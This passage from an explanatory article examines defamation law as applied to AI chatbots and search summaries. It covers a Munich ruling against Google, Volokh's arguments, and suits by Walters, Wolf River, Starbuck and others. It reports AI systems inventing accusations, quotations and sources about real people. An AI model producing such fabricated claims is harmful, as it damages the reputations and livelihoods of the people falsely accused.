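Merging sources can also introduce a false claim, a problem a Munich court considered in 2026. When people searched Google for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond along with the word "scam", an AI Overview described the company as known for dubious business practices. Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court found the overview had combined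 material from several sites into an answer with a structure none of them had. A newspaper that merged two accurate agency stories about different companies would lose the wire service defense for the same reason.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reported that the judges rejected this because the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. The judges ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, and Google said it would appeal.

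### Arguments over protecting AI companies

Volokh became interested in the subject in March 2023, when ChatGPT responded to him with a claim that a public figure had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The response included an invented Reuters quotation as support, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The wire service defense could not cover such a claim, because Reuters never sent the report.

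The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* seriously considers an argument for immunity for AI companies. The argument is that a chatbot's answer can be a useful first step in research, much as a neighbor's tip can help the police. The law protects people who report honest suspicions because the police will investigate before they act. If chatbot users also investigated before acting, it might make sense to protect AI companies in a similar way.

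Volokh doubts that they would. He imagines a patient who looks up a doctor and reads a false quotation about a malpractice verdict. The patient has little reason to check it, because there are plenty of other doctors. Choosing another doctor barely affects the patient, but many such choices could ruin the first doctor's practice. He expects the problem to grow as models improve, because people will check them less.

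Others worry about the cost of lawsuits. Volokh concedes in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that allowing some claims would lead to many more, sound or not. He also acknowledges in *Large Libel Models* (2023) that judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which safeguards were feasible. He still favors liability in some cases, such as when a company learns of a specific falsehood and does nothing, or negligently omits a reasonable safeguard.

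His evidence for negligence includes OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4, which discusses several kinds of harmful output but never mentions libel or reputation. He argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that a company that works hard to block offensive but legal text may be acting unreasonably if it ignores libel. The omission suggests that libel was not a priority for OpenAI, though it doesn't prove that the company took no precautions.

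The James Madison Institute (2025) published a narrower proposal that builds on Section 230, an American law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. An AI provider would lose that protection only if the claim met every condition on a list, including actual harm and the provider's failure to act within a reasonable time after a complaint. This would spare companies from many weak lawsuits, but someone who lost a job over a false answer before learning of it could probably recover nothing for that loss.

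The reasoning in *Layne* supports protection for some AI errors much better than for others. If a model accurately repeats a false AP story and credits AP, the person defamed can still sue AP, and the AI company could hardly investigate every story itself. If the model adds the accusation, there is no other author to sue, and the company can check much more easily, by using software to compare the answer with the pages it cites. A rule modeled on the wire service defense could therefore protect accurate, credited summaries of reputable sources and leave the company liable for anything its model adds.

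Even this limited protection has a drawback. The Florida judges observed that a libel does more harm when it circulates more widely, and a popular AI assistant can repeat a news agency's mistake to far more people than a Tampa newspaper could.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and Meta

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023, in what appears to have been the first lawsuit of this kind. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Walters of defrauding and embezzling from the foundation. The complaint was real, but the model had made up the accusation against Walters, so comparing the summary with the complaint would have exposed the error.

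Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that she found a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters had not shown that the journalist believed it. The ABA Journal reports that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, which counted in OpenAI's favor, and that Cason found neither negligence nor actual malice. Public figures must prove actual malice in American libel cases, which means showing that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

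Volokh had argued that disclaimers should not protect AI companies. A newspaper can't escape liability for calling someone a child molester by adding that the claim might be inaccurate. Even if a chatbot's users accept the risk of errors, they can't waive the rights of the people it accuses. Cason's ruling conflicts with this less than it might seem, because it concerned one journalist who had seen the warnings and apparently did not believe the answer.

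Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges that it lost customers who believed a false claim they found through Google. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed canceled contracts, and former customers explained that Google searches had turned up a lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the state had never sued the company. The company says in its complaint that Google's AI Overview cited many sources for the claim but that none of them contained it. If so, Google's model produced the falsehood, and checking the cited pages would have caught it.

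One customer canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 after reading the claims. Wolf River sued Google that month and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. By June it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. The courts have spent much of the time since then deciding where the case should be heard. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The judge did not rule on disclaimers or on whether the statements were defamatory.

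Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies. He sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Claims Journal (2026) reports only that he later dropped the case. According to techyes' *Anti diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now*, a repost of an article from The Verge, the two sides settled and Meta hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot. No court established whether the chatbot invented the claim or found it in a source, or ruled on disclaimers.

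Starbuck's suit against Google is ongoing. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss it (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Starbuck is suing over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false claims that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. He alleges that Google's AI made up the accusations and the sources it gave for them. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

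Google relied on its disclaimers and on the Walters ruling. Adams left the disclaimers for later because she did not yet know what warnings users had seen. She also pointed out that Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, and that Starbuck, unlike Walters, says he had warned the company. Starbuck says he wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before all 22 statements, and that its legal department received the letters. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the people responsible did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

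Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot's output. He says the output included statements that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accuses of constantly getting facts about him wrong. Adams allowed the allegations because Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible at this stage. To prove them, Starbuck will need stronger evidence, such as Google's own records.

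Secondhand reports have also misdescribed the suit. Claims Journal wrote that the ruling could leave Google liable for linking Starbuck to a white supremacist and for offering arguments for his execution, but those answers date from 2023 and are not among the 22 statements. A Google spokesperson who had not yet reviewed the complaint made a similar mistake when he said that most of the claims related to errors the company had dealt with in 2023.

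*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes newer claims against Google and X.AI by a man named Grybniak, who had settled a civil case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement involved negligence and registration rules, and an accurate source existed, but he alleges that the companies' models presented it as fraud. Checking only whether the settlement was real would have missed this alleged distortion.

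None of these plaintiffs, except possibly Starbuck in the Meta case, is suing because a model accurately repeated a false news story. The American rulings so far therefore leave open whether an AI company could use anything like the wire service defense for an error its model repeated from a source.

### Who pays for an unchecked answer

If a general warning is enough to avoid liability, AI companies have little legal reason to check, because a warning costs almost nothing. The person accused then bears the loss. The Wall Street Journal reported that, as of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages in a defamation suit over a chatbot's answers.

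Making companies liable only after a complaint gives them a reason to fix known errors, but somebody has to find the errors first. People can't check what a chatbot tells others about them in private the way they can check a newspaper. Wolf River found out because customers explained why they were leaving, but Volokh's imaginary patient would have called another doctor without saying why. Complaints also don't always work. In the Munich case, Google's overview gave a similar answer after the publishers had sent a formal warning.

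A strict version of the repetition rule would shift the burden to the AI company, which would have to verify accusations or leave them out. The company might omit all allegations of misconduct because that would be cheapest, and users would lose accurate reports along with false ones.

Defamation law doesn't cover most of the errors that spread through secondhand reporting. The Florida judges wrote that the law does not redress "every casual misstatement of fact". Nobody could have sued the Express for putting £15.8 billion in the wrong year, and the syndicated reading list with ten nonexistent books mostly damaged the reputations of the people who published it.
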